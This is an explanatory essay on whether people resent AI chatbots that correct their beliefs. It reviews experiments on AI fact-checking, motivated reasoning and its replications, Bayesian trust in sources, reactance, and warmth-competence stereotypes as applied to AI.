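# Will people resent AI systems that correct their beliefs, and what follows

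## What it means to resent a correction, and how it is measured

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most current ones, including ChatGPT and Grok, run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from many books, news articles and websites to produce a plausible continuation of whatever a user types. People use chatbots to look things up and settle arguments, so some of the answers contradict the user. Such an answer is a correction, a message telling someone that a claim they believe or have shared is false or unsupported. Researchers have long studied corrections from other people and from fact-checking organisations. Corrections from AI are newer, and people might accept them, ignore them, or turn against the AI and the companies behind it.

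*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT argued with people about economics, using pairs of opposing statements. A Republican voter in the United States might say that tax cuts pay for themselves because lower taxes encourage work and investment, which grows the economy and raises government revenue. The opposing statement is that the evidence is against this, because the extra growth is usually too small to make up for the lost revenue, so the deficit widens. A Democrat might say that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing, and the opposing statement is that it worsens both.

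### Four reactions

Suppose the reply goes down badly. Talk of a "backlash" tends to run together four different things that might follow.

The correction may leave the voter's belief unchanged. Researchers measure belief change by asking for a rating before and after the correction and taking the difference. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, used a scale from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). An unchanged rating shows only that the correction failed to persuade, and it may not show even that, because some people misread what the chatbot told them. For this reason, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) classifies belief changes twice, once by the position the AI took and once by the position the participant thought it took.

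A correction can also backfire, leaving people more convinced of the claim than they would otherwise have been. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* describes a "worldview" backfire effect, in which the correction conflicts with someone's basic ideas about how society should run. A person who starts at 100, the top of the belief scale, can't report a stronger belief, even if the correction angers them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked participants to pick a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, which left room for their belief to rise or fall.

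A third possibility is that the voter thinks worse of the AI. The same 2026 experiments asked people to rate the chatbot from "adversarial" to "collaborative" and from "unbiased" to "biased", both on scales from -2 to 2, and to rate their trust in generative AI from 1 to 7. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked how persuasive the arguments were, how much people trusted chatbots to give reliable information, and how likely they were to use ChatGPT again to challenge their opinions. Someone can decide that a chatbot is unreliable on tax policy without feeling any hostility towards it, so the adversarial rating is a closer measure of ill feeling than the reliability rating.

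Finally, the voter may act against the AI. They might insult it in public, stop using it, or support rules that restrict it. In *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, Caramancion (2026) recorded whether each of 100 corrections posted on X drew a personal attack within 24 hours. In *The difference between 'agree to disagree' and 'you're wrong'*, a study of disagreement between people, Molnar and Loewenstein (2026) asked participants how likely they would be to avoid, distrust or block the writer of a hypothetical post. Their answers are stated intentions, and many people who say they will block someone never do.

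Arguing back is harder to classify. DiGiuseppe and Robison had an LLM compare pairs of conversations and pick the one in which the human was more argumentative, then used a statistical model to turn those choices into a score for each person. They scored dismissiveness separately, which makes sense because a user who demands evidence from the chatbot is still engaging with it.

Resentment here means enduring ill feeling toward the corrector. It covers the third and fourth reactions when they last, and it shows in ratings, hostile replies, avoidance or support for restriction. A rating given a minute after someone loses an argument may record a passing irritation. Participants in the 2024 experiments were asked about their beliefs again ten days and two months later, and ratings of the AI need to be repeated in the same way before anyone can be confident that they show a grudge.

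Here are four invented people who each hear the correction about tax cuts. Higher belief ratings mean more confidence that the cuts pay for themselves, and higher chatbot ratings mean a better opinion of the chatbot.

| Person | Belief before | Belief after | Chatbot rating before | Chatbot rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80 | 45 | 70 | 40 |
| Omar | 80 | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Peg | 80 | 90 | 70 | 70 |
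| Lars | 80 | 77 | 70 | 35 |
| Average | 80 | 73 | 70 | 55 |

Ruth has largely given up the claim and resents the chatbot for it. Omar rather enjoyed the conversation but has not changed his mind. Peg is more sure of the claim than ever but bears no ill will, while Lars barely changed his mind and now rates the chatbot half as highly as before. A researcher who measured only belief would report a modest success, an average fall of seven points in belief, and would miss Lars's anger. The average would also hide Peg's increased certainty.

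Ruth is probably the most awkward case for anyone who wants to build a truthful AI, one that avoids stating falsehoods whatever its user or owner would like to hear. The correction worked, but if she now takes her questions to a more agreeable chatbot, she may never read another.

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) compares three ways of correcting a chatbot's errors: by the chatbot itself, by an expert, or by a webpage. It measures participants' belief in the error separately from their trust in the chatbot, so it can show whether a correction changes one without the other.

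### Contested group beliefs

Someone who mistakenly thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia may be embarrassed to learn that it is Canberra, but none of their friends will see changing their mind as a betrayal.

The claim about tax cuts is different because it signals which side a person is on. A contested group belief is a claim that members of a group tend to hold, that outsiders dispute, and that signals membership. The belief that Washington is the capital doesn't qualify, because Republicans and Democrats both hold it. A person who gives up a contested group belief may lose some standing among people they care about. This creates a motive for identity-protective cognition, which means judging evidence in the way that keeps one in good standing with one's group.

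A contested group belief also differs from a value judgement. "Tax cuts raise revenue" is a factual claim, whereas "taxes should be lower" is a view about what government ought to do, which no revenue figures could disprove. Molnar and Loewenstein make the same distinction using immigration. Two people may want different levels of it, which is a difference in values, or they may disagree about whether immigrants commit more crime than people born in the US, which is a dispute about facts. In practice people confuse the two, because they use facts to defend their values and then treat a disagreement as the other person's error. A chatbot can do the same if it treats a user's preference for low taxes as a factual mistake.

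Under this definition, a contested group belief can be true, and sometimes the group is right and the correction is wrong. DiGiuseppe and Robison used the consensus of orthodox academic economists as their standard. That is reasonable for an experiment, but a supporter of rent control could fairly ask why that consensus should settle the matter.

Whether a claim is a badge also depends on who holds it, and can vary by country. Some Democrats think tax cuts pay for themselves, and giving up that belief would do little to hurt their standing with other Democrats. DiGiuseppe and Robison therefore checked separately whether each person's misconception fit or contradicted their own party's position. Researchers call a claim or a source congruent when it is in line with a person's political side and incongruent when it is opposed.

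Answers on a belief scale can also be hard to interpret. A loyal party member may answer 90 to show support for the party when their honest estimate is nearer 60, and researchers can't tell from the number alone whether this has happened.

### Corrections people ask for and corrections they do not

The voter in the opening exchange stated an opinion without asking whether it was true. If they had asked "is it true that tax cuts pay for themselves?", the same answer from the chatbot would have been a requested correction. People who ask may already have doubts, or may at least have accepted that the answer could go against them. Someone who asks for help drafting a speech on tax policy and is told that its premise is wrong has not accepted that possibility.

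DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested both situations in one experiment. Participants saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw ChatGPT's fact-check under every headline, while another could press a button to reveal it. Because participants were randomly assigned to groups, it is fair to compare everyone who had the button with everyone who did not. Comparing people who pressed the button with those who chose not to is less reliable, because they may have differed from the start, for instance in how much they trusted AI or how doubtful they already were.

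Even "requested" can mean several things. In the experiments in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), participants typed their own questions about a headline to a chatbot and then rated their trust in the headline a second time. They chose what to ask, but they had to ask something, because they could not submit the second rating without at least one exchange.

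On a public platform, one answer can be both a requested and an unrequested correction. Users of X often reply to somebody else's post with "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the platform's AI assistant, posts its verdict underneath. Wack and Warren (2026) study these queries in *Fact-check?*. The person who tagged Grok requested the check, but the post's author did not, and may be corrected in front of their followers. Some people tag Grok only to mock the author and don't want to know the answer. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) point out in *@GrokSet* that the audience also matters, because people on a social platform are managing a visible identity, which they need not do in a private chat. Researchers who count angry replies to Grok therefore need to report who wrote them.

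### Reading an experiment

People's answers can change between two measurements even without a correction, because their views drift, they get bored, or they answer inconsistently. A before-and-after difference alone therefore does not show that the correction caused the change. To account for this, experimenters randomly assign some participants to a control group, which goes through much the same procedure without the correction. In the 2024 experiments by Costello and colleagues, the control participants also talked with the AI, but about an unrelated topic. If corrected participants fall from 75 to 62 on the belief scale while the control group falls from 75 to 74, the correction accounts for 12 points of the 13-point drop.

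Peg's case in the table shows why a test for backfire in particular needs a control group. Her rating rose by ten points, but it might have risen without the correction. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* sets out a stricter test, in which people answer questions before the correction, straight after it and a week later, and are compared with people who saw no correction. It also uses several questions for each outcome, because random variation in the answers to a single question can look like backfire.

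Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert results into a standardised effect size. The usual one is Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (mean of corrected group − mean of control group) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings spread around their average, and "pooled" means combined across the two groups. Suppose final ratings average 62 in the corrected group, with a standard deviation of 26, and 74 in the control group, with a standard deviation of 22. If the groups are the same size, the pooled standard deviation is √((26² + 22²) ÷ 2), or about 24. Then *d* = (62 − 74) ÷ 24 = −0.5, which means the correction lowered belief by half a standard deviation. (Many papers drop the minus sign or reverse the scale, so it helps to check which direction counts as success.) With 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range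 of true effects that fit the data, would run from about −0.7 to −0.3.

By a convention from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Cohen himself warned against applying those labels across very different fields, as *Veterinarians' brief guide to confidence intervals* notes. The label also depends on which standard deviation is used. If the researchers had divided the same 12 points by a standard deviation of 15, *d* would be 0.8, and the effect would be "large" instead of "medium" even though people had changed their minds by the same amount. This can easily happen when a study admits only people who already believe the claim, since their starting ratings are close together. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* recommends stating which standard deviation was used and comparing an effect with others in the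 same literature. Where a study gives the change in points, that number is often easier to interpret.

Preregistration guards against a different problem, which is that researchers can choose what to report after seeing their results. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists three features: researchers write down their design and analysis, post the plan publicly before they see any results, and then report everything they planned. Work on resentment needs this more than most because one experiment may measure belief, trust, perceived bias, willingness to return and hostility, and then split each by party. By the usual standard, a test of an effect that does not exist has a 5% chance of coming out "significant". With twenty such tests, all independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

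### What each kind of evidence can show

Psychological theory offers reasons to expect one reaction over another, but those predictions need testing. Experiments can test them because random assignment separates the effect of a correction from everything else about a person. However, experiments are less realistic than everyday conversations. Participants are usually paid to finish, so researchers rarely see them walk away, which is perhaps the most natural way to show annoyance. Some participants guess what the study is about and answer accordingly. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* raises this as one possible source of apparent backfire. The chatbot may also be unusually pushy. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed theirs to be as persuasive as it could without making up evidence, and someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about tax policy may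 get a much milder answer.

Simulated social media feeds are a compromise between a familiar setting and experimental control. *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (LSE USAPP blog, 2025) describes an experiment that showed people fictional posts and randomised the fact-check along with details such as the profile picture.

Platform data record what people do when no researcher is asking them questions. But the corrections were not assigned at random, and most people don't respond, so the data don't show how they reacted. The data also miss some of the people who did react. When Wack and Warren looked again in August 2026 for posts that users had asked Grok about in January and February, 11.5% were no longer available. The missing posts would include any that an author deleted in anger after Grok's verdict.

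Opinion surveys reach people who never post online, but respondents who say they distrust AI may be thinking of their jobs or electricity bills, and may never have had a chatbot correct them. Political cases, in which an owner retrains a chatbot or a government restricts one after an unwelcome answer, show what people with power are prepared to do. However, these cases are few and have no control group, and a politician's denunciation of a chatbot may not reflect how the party's voters feel when it corrects them in private.

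## Theory: do people reject facts to protect their standing in a group?

A voter who comes to accept that humans are warming the planet has no effect on the climate but might lose friends. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues based a theory of public disagreement on that imbalance. Their theory is probably the best-known reason to expect trouble for an AI that corrects people.

### What a belief costs the person who holds it

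Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) point out in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that only a few factual questions become signs of loyalty to one political side. Americans split by party over whether humans are warming the climate or whether gun bans cut crime, but not over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections.

Once that has happened, an ordinary person has two reasons to care which answer they reach. The first is accuracy, but being right on these questions brings the individual almost no benefit, because one person's votes and purchases are too small to change the risk or the policy. The second is acceptance by the people they depend on. Someone who reaches an answer their group considers wrong may lose their friends' trust, and in some places their customers. Discounting unwelcome evidence is therefore in their interest. Kahan and colleagues describe identity-protective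 cognition as a form of psychological self-defence, and don't suppose that anyone reasons this out.

If each person sensibly protects their friendships by rejecting facts, a country will be slow to agree on whether its policies work, and everyone will live with the bad ones. No individual can fix this by being more open-minded, because they would damage their friendships without changing the policies.

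One objection to this theory is that people could accept the evidence in private and keep repeating the group's line in public. The theory works only if this is difficult, and perhaps it is, because friends notice half-hearted agreement and pretending for years is tiring. But the objection is stronger when a chatbot makes the correction, because nobody else is present and the user can concede the point and never mention it again.

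Kahan's argument also depends on the belief having no practical consequences for the person who holds it. This is true of beliefs about the deficit, but a wrong belief about a medicine someone is taking can put them in hospital. The argument therefore gives less reason to expect people to resist correction about their medicine, even if the medicine has become a political issue.

### The survey behind the idea

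Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, used the idea to explain the "white-male effect". White men in the United States worry less than women and minorities about many hazards, from pollution to handguns, and differences in education do not account for it. The researchers surveyed 1,800 people and sorted them by worldview on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualistic to communitarian.

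The gap came from white men who were both hierarchical and individualistic. On the website of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan put them at less than a sixth of the population and wrote that the general "white male" effect disappears once their extreme scepticism is taken into account. His explanation is that men with this outlook gain status from positions in industry and from owning guns. If industry and guns are dangerous, the government has a reason to restrict them and other people have a reason to look down on the men involved. Other groups had their own patterns, which fits the idea that everyone defends their standing.

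Kahan also reasoned that the same men should worry more than other people when the supposed danger comes from regulation itself, and he reported newer survey data in which they did. This is a better test than the original finding, because a general lack of fear could not explain the result. But these men may have read different newspapers or trusted different experts, and because researchers can't randomly assign worldviews, a survey can't easily separate those influences from a wish to protect their status.

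### Skin cream and handguns

The 2017 paper reports an experiment designed to get closer to the motive. In spring 2013 the researchers gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and a habit of using them carefully. Each person then read about one invented study and said what it showed. In one version the study tested a skin cream. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, reprint the numbers:

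| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The cream made things worse. Of the 298 people who used it, 223 (75%) got better, compared with 107 of the 128 (84%) who did not use it. The cream looks like a success because 223 is the biggest number in the table, but the groups are different sizes, so the right comparison is between proportions.

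Another version used the same four numbers for cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, with columns for whether crime rose or fell. The researchers randomly swapped the column headings, so the table showed some people that the ban cut crime and others that it raised crime.

Across all versions, 59% of people got the answer wrong, which is worse than chance. Highly numerate people did much better on the skin cream version, and three quarters of the most numerate tenth got it right. Only 57% of that tenth got the gun ban version right. Liberals and conservatives read the skin cream table equally well, but on guns each side did better when the correct answer suited its views.

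Surprisingly, more numerate people did this more. Among people who scored three out of nine on numeracy, those whose side the table supported were 25 percentage points more likely to read it correctly than those whose side it undermined. Among people who scored seven, the gap was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues suggest that everyone starts with the quick reading and looks harder only if the answer is unwelcome, and that only the numerate then find the mistake.

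If that were right, the users best able to follow a chatbot's evidence would also be the best at finding ways to reject it. But the original estimate was imprecise. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could have been as low as 4.

### What the replications left standing

Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 3,000 people and a preregistered plan. According to Yu and Opfer, the replication did not find that numeracy generally widened the political gap. The original researchers had argued that many failed replications used small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, and that defence remained open to them.

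Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tried to meet that objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They kept the original numbers in the table and recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, after checking with one of the original authors that the panel was good enough. Besides gun control, they added health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and higher taxes as topics.

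Numeracy helped people read the table by the same amount whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control the pattern even ran the other way. The less numerate half were 19 points more accurate when the table suited their politics, against 2 points for the more numerate half, although that difference could be chance. (Stagnaro and colleagues class the results of Persson's team as mixed, and they mention an Australian study that did reproduce the original finding. They also list six papers that did not.)

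But one part of the original result held up. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it favoured their own side. This bias is real, but much smaller than the 25 and 45 points in the original experiment.

Swedish results also show a bias, but numeracy did not affect it consistently. Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, gave tables to about 1,200 people. Those who put equality ahead of employers' freedom to choose were 13 points less likely to read a table correctly when it showed that companies with gender quotas had done worse. Those who saw themselves as "Swedes" more than "world citizens" were 14 points less likely to read a table correctly when it showed that crime had fallen in places that took in refugees. Numerate people were less biased about refugees but more biased about quotas. A 45-second time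 limit changed neither bias, which does not fit well with the view that people need time to reason their way out of a fact.

Studies do not always find political bias in how people read evidence. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) showed 1,114 people tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine, and Democrats and Republicans read them about equally well. Perhaps people read more carefully because their own health was at stake, which would be consistent with Kahan's argument, but the study did not test that.

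So the evidence supports a weaker form of the theory. Group loyalty biases how people read evidence on some subjects, by roughly ten points, and intelligence doesn't reliably remove the bias or make it worse. In all of these experiments, participants said what a table showed and nobody contradicted them, so the results can't show whether a correction would have made them angry.

### The rival account: people trust different sources

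Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, reviewed the research on why Americans disagree about climate change. They concluded that people may be trying to get the right answer but disagreeing about which evidence is credible, and that this explanation fits the research as well as motivated reasoning does.

Bayes' rule is the standard for this kind of reasoning. It calculates how strongly a person should believe a claim after hearing a correction, based on how likely they thought the claim was beforehand, how likely they would be to hear the correction if the claim were true, and how likely they would be to hear it if the claim were false.

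P(claim true, given the correction) = P(true) × P(correction if true) ÷ [P(true) × P(correction if true) + P(false) × P(correction if false)]

Suppose Joan and Victor both think there is an 80% chance that tax cuts pay for themselves. A chatbot tells each of them, in the same words, that the claim is false. They differ only in how reliable they think the chatbot is.

Joan thinks the chatbot gets questions like this right 90% of the time, so she would expect to hear the correction 10% of the time if the claim were true and 90% of the time if it were false. Her new probability that the claim is true is (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or 31%.

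Victor thinks it gets them right only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. His new belief is (0.8 × 0.45) ÷ (0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.55), or 77%.

Joan and Victor began with the same rating and are now 46 points apart. Victor followed the same rule as Joan, though a researcher who looked only at the ratings might call him closed-minded. A third person, who thinks the company trained its chatbot to mislead people like him and that it is right only 40% of the time, would go up to 86%. That would count as a backfire, even if he were neither angry nor worried about his standing with his friends.

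None of this makes Victor correct about tax cuts. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, he has misjudged it and missed a chance to learn something.

*When Truth Misleads* (2026) applies the same logic to groups, citing work by Jern and colleagues from 2014. If someone has a consistent view of which sources are honest, following Bayes' rule can mean sticking with a trusted source from their own side when an outsider contradicts it. There is also some evidence that careful thinkers follow the rule more closely. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) examined how people revised their political beliefs. Strömbäck and colleagues report that those who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers came closer to the conclusions an unbiased Bayesian would reach.

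#### Losing trust without a grudge

People also learn about the chatbot from what it tells them. Suppose Victor thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot is as reliable as Joan believes and a 50% chance that it is slanted. A slanted chatbot would dispute the claim 90% of the time, whether or not the claim was true.

Because he is fairly sure of the claim, he would expect a reliable chatbot to dispute it only 26% of the time (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) and a slanted one to dispute it 90% of the time. The correction is therefore evidence of slant, and his confidence that the chatbot is reliable should fall from 50% to 22%. His belief in the claim should also fall, from 80% to 69%. If he had thought the claim only 20% likely to begin with, the same correction would have lowered his confidence in the chatbot by just five points.

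This matters for measuring resentment, because a confident believer who rates a chatbot lower after one correction may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from what they already believed. They may also stop asking it about politics, as anyone might with an adviser they thought was biased. Insulting the chatbot or refusing to use it for unrelated tasks, such as finding recipes, is harder to explain this way.

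### Why experiments struggle to separate them

An experimenter might send the tax correction to 500 Republicans and 500 Democrats who believe the claim, and find that the Republicans change their minds less. Kahan would expect this, because the belief signals group membership for Republicans. But the Republicans may also have been surer of the claim or trusted AI less. The experimenter can randomize who receives a correction but not who is a Republican, so a comparison of the two parties includes all of these differences.

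Two people can give the evidence exactly the same weight, yet one can look much more stubborn on a belief scale because they started out more certain. Joan starts at 80% and falls by 49 points. Someone who trusts the chatbot as much as she does but starts at 95% should fall by only 27 points, to 68%.

Extra scrutiny of unwelcome evidence also doesn't settle whether people are protecting their standing in a group. If a bathroom scale showed that you had gained or lost 12 kilograms overnight, you would check the scale. People who care only about accuracy look harder at surprising results, and for a committed partisan the unwelcome results are usually the surprising ones.

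When Stagnaro and colleagues asked people about their prior beliefs and adjusted for the answers, the advantage for politically welcome tables shrank only from 9.3 points to 8.1, so prior beliefs do not seem to explain most of it. Yu and Opfer found nearly the opposite among 1,000 people recruited online. Numeracy did not widen the gap between the parties, but it did help people more when the table agreed with what they already thought, even when the table was about skin cream, which is not a partisan topic. I give Stagnaro's result more weight because the sample was larger and representative, whereas Yu and Opfer had not planned their analysis of prior attitudes in advance. But one or two questions measure a prior belief crudely, so the remaining advantage may partly reflect prior beliefs that the questions missed.

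Creating the motive in the laboratory is a cleaner approach. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, asked people to interpret signals with more than one possible explanation, and sometimes set payments that made them want one answer to be true. Most participants averaged across the explanations, and the payments barely affected their beliefs. A substantial minority picked whichever explanation fitted best, and their beliefs moved about 8 points towards the answer the payments favoured.

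Someone corrected by a chatbot can likewise explain the correction by concluding that the chatbot is reliable or that it is slanted. Qiao's result suggests that some people will choose between these explanations partly by which one they would like to be true, although the small payment in that study is a poor proxy for a friendship.

The two accounts may also describe different stages of one process. Bayes' rule takes Victor's distrust of the chatbot as given, and he may have picked up that distrust from friends who would think less of him for trusting the chatbot. In that case, he reasons properly from a starting point he got from his group. A company could still help by showing him evidence that its chatbot is reliable, but he would have social reasons not to look at it.

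### Reactance

Some people resent being told what to think, whatever the subject. The American psychologist Jack Brehm explained this in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). When a message seems to threaten a freedom people believe they have to do or think something, they want that freedom back. They may restore it by clinging to the opinion they were told to give up, by doing what they were told not to do, or by becoming hostile to whoever sent the message. The reaction should be stronger when they value the freedom more or the pressure is heavier.

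People can resent a correction even when no group is involved and they don't distrust the source. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia might calmly accept "It's actually Canberra" but be quite annoyed by "You need to stop repeating this," even if they know the second message is accurate.

A chatbot can't forbid anyone to hold an opinion, so the threat may often be mild. It is greater when the user didn't ask for the correction, and greater still when the correction replaces the help they wanted. Someone who asks for a speech about tax cuts and gets only a lecture has been denied a choice as well as contradicted. The theory explains brief anger better than lasting resentment, although a chatbot that lectures people every day could presumably turn one into the other.

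### What each account predicts for an AI corrector

These statements follow from the theories, with some interpretation, and evidence about AI could count against any of them.

1. If people are protecting their standing, they will accept a correction more readily in a private chat than under a post their friends can read. On the Bayesian account an audience should make no difference to what they believe, though it may affect what they admit.

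2. Take two people who are equally sure of a claim and equally trusting of the AI, one of whom belongs to a group that treats the claim as a badge. Kahan's theory implies that this person will change their mind less. If they change equally, trust and prior belief are enough to explain resistance.

3. People should resist less when an error would hurt them personally, even on a political subject. This also follows from Kahan's argument, since accuracy is then worth something to the individual.

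4. On the Bayesian account, belief change should track how reliable people thought the AI was before it corrected them. A warning that the chatbot is biased should weaken an otherwise identical correction. (Kahan's theory allows for this too, if the warning makes the chatbot look like a voice from the other side, so the result would not decide between them.)

5. If falling trust is a Bayesian inference, it should fall furthest among people who were surest of the claim, and recover when the AI proves right about things they can check for themselves. Ill feeling that outlasts such a record would need another explanation.

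6. Reactance should make people angrier at bossy or unrequested corrections on any subject, including the capital of Australia. Softer wording should reduce the anger even when the evidence is the same.

7. The original motivated numeracy result implies that the most numerate users will resist unwelcome evidence most. After the replications, I would bet against it.

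## Theory: is AI disliked in the way that capable outgroups are?

Victor, the voter who suspected his chatbot of being slanted, held that opinion before it corrected him. Bayes' rule takes such opinions as given, but social psychologists have a theory about how people form them about groups of people, and some researchers now apply it to AI. The theory implies that people have a particular kind of dislike for outgroups (groups they see as "them" and not "us") that seem capable but unfriendly. If AI falls into that category, accurate corrections could do it more harm than good, because they would show that it is capable without showing that it means well.

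### Warmth, competence and envy

Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) set out the stereotype content model in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*. The model has two dimensions, warmth (how friendly and trustworthy a group seems) and competence (how capable it seems). In the model, a group's position in society determines how people rate it on both. People see high-status groups as competent and groups that compete with their own as cold.

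The researchers asked 73 students and 38 other adults, all in Massachusetts, to rate how American society views 23 groups, including rich people, housewives and welfare recipients, rather than give their own views. Participants also rated each group's status, based on its jobs, income and education. Finally, they rated how much each group competed with people like themselves, for instance whether more power for the group would mean less for people like them.

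Status predicted competence almost perfectly among the students, with a correlation of 0.98 (1 would be perfect). Groups seen as more competitive were rated less warm, but this correlation was weaker, at −0.68 for the students and −0.53 for the other adults. These figures compare the average ratings of whole groups. Within one person's answers, the correlation between competition and warmth was weak, averaging −0.22 for students and −0.11 for the others, and for about a quarter of people it didn't run in the predicted direction. Fiske and colleagues suggest that some participants rushed, since each had 598 ratings to give. Even so, the model seems to describe a society's shared stereotypes better than any one person's opinions, which makes it less useful for predicting how a particular user will react to a chatbot.

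The model also links each combination of warmth and competence to an emotion: pity, admiration, contempt or envy. In *The BIAS Map* (2007), Cuddy, Fiske and Glick added the behaviour that tends to go with each emotion. The examples below are American stereotypes, not descriptions of the groups.

| | Less competent | More competent |
|---|---|---|
| **Warmer** | Pity: people help the group but also neglect it (elderly people) | Admiration: people help the group and seek its company (close allies) |
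| **Colder** | Contempt: people attack the group and neglect it (welfare recipients) | Envy: people cooperate with the group but may attack it (rich people) |

Envy is the emotion that matters for AI. *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception* (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2008) describes it as a mixture of resentment and respect. Someone who envies a group admits that it has done well, and so has reason to cooperate with it. Prejudiced students will still pick a classmate for a team project if they think the classmate's ethnic group is clever, and shoppers will buy from shopkeepers they dislike.

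In bad times the same reputation becomes dangerous for a group. People who want someone to blame for a lost war or a ruined economy look for a culprit with the means and the motive, which rules out groups they think of as helpless. Cuddy and colleagues' main example is antisemitism. Medieval Christians tolerated Jews as moneylenders for long periods and then turned to pogroms and expulsions, and the Nazis blamed a supposed conspiracy of Jewish financiers for Germany's defeat and economic collapse.

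This account has better evidence for the link between envy and mixed behaviour than for the claim that cooperation turns into attack when a society is under strain. A telephone survey of 571 Americans about 20 groups supports the link. In an experiment with invented immigrant groups, people expected more envy towards newcomers who had high status and competed with locals, but the experiment did not find the extra contempt that the model predicts for competitive groups with low status. Neither study tested what happens under strain, so the claim about attack rests on historical cases, and historians could name other causes for all of them.

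Hostility to chatbots is not comparable to a pogrom, but it could follow the same sequence, in which people cooperate with a group they resent and then turn against it when conditions worsen. If people envy AI as they envy capable outgroups, heavy use of chatbots doesn't show that people accept them. An accountant could use one every day, resent it throughout, and vote to restrict it in the year her firm cuts staff. Her anger would then depend more on the job market than on anything the chatbot told her about taxes.

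### Criticism from outsiders and from do-gooders

Envy concerns what a group is, but people who resent a correction are also reacting to what the corrector did. Two other lines of research cover that reaction more directly.

In *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) had Australians read favourable or unfavourable comments about Australians, attributed to either an Australian or a foreigner. Readers reacted worse to the same unfavourable comments when they came from a foreigner, and thought worse of the speaker. The speaker's nationality mattered much less when the comments were favourable. Psychologists call this stronger reaction to outsiders' criticism the intergroup sensitivity effect.

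The usual explanation is that people assume an insider, but not an outsider, criticises the group because they care about it. Knowing the group well doesn't seem to make up for being an outsider. In a later experiment, Hornsey and Imani (2004) presented some of the foreign critics as having long experience of living in Australia, and Australians received them no better than foreigners who had very little.

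That is a bad sign for chatbots, since the main reason to listen to one is that it knows a lot. A chatbot can't be a Republican or a Catholic, and it can't show, as a lifelong member can, that it has the party's or the Church's interests at heart. But the Australians were reading criticism of Australians, whereas a chatbot that says "tax cuts don't pay for themselves" is criticising a claim, though a Republican may still take it as an insult. The risk of that should be greater if the chatbot also explains why Republicans believe such things than if it sticks to the revenue figures.

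Minson and Monin (2012) studied resentment that arises without any criticism. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, they asked meat eaters to write down words they associated with vegetarians. Almost half (47%) wrote something negative, and people who expected vegetarians to feel morally superior to them wrote harsher words. In a second study, some participants rated vegetarians after saying how they thought vegetarians would judge the morals of meat eaters, and others rated them before. Those who imagined the judgement first gave lower ratings, which suggests that the expected reproach causes some of the dislike.

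Users may well feel that their morals are in question when they ask about meat, vaccines or flying, because a factual answer reflects on how they live. They probably don't feel this when they ask about tax revenue. But vegetarians annoy meat eaters partly by doing something that meat eaters could do and don't. A chatbot gives nothing up, so it is hard to feel morally inferior to it, though it can sound preachy. If do-gooder derogation applies to chatbots at all, moral commentary should provoke it more than factual correction does.

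### Where people place AI

Several teams have asked people to rate AI on warmth and competence. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine studies with 3,300 people in total. In one, 154 people rated existing AI systems from 1 to 5. Systems that play games against people were seen as competent and cold, scoring 3.65 for competence and 2.66 for warmth. Recommender systems, such as Netflix's film suggestions, scored 3.27 and 2.70. Virtual assistants such as Siri scored 3.68 and 3.11, which the researchers count as high on both.

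The labels "warm" and "cold" make the differences sound bigger than they are. In the 2002 study, the non-student adults gave the envied groups an average of 3.78 for competence and 2.94 for warmth, also on a scale from 1 to 5. The assistants labeled "warm" scored close to that. The comparison is rough because the two studies asked different people different questions, but a warmth score just above the midpoint is weak evidence that people see AI differently from the envied groups.

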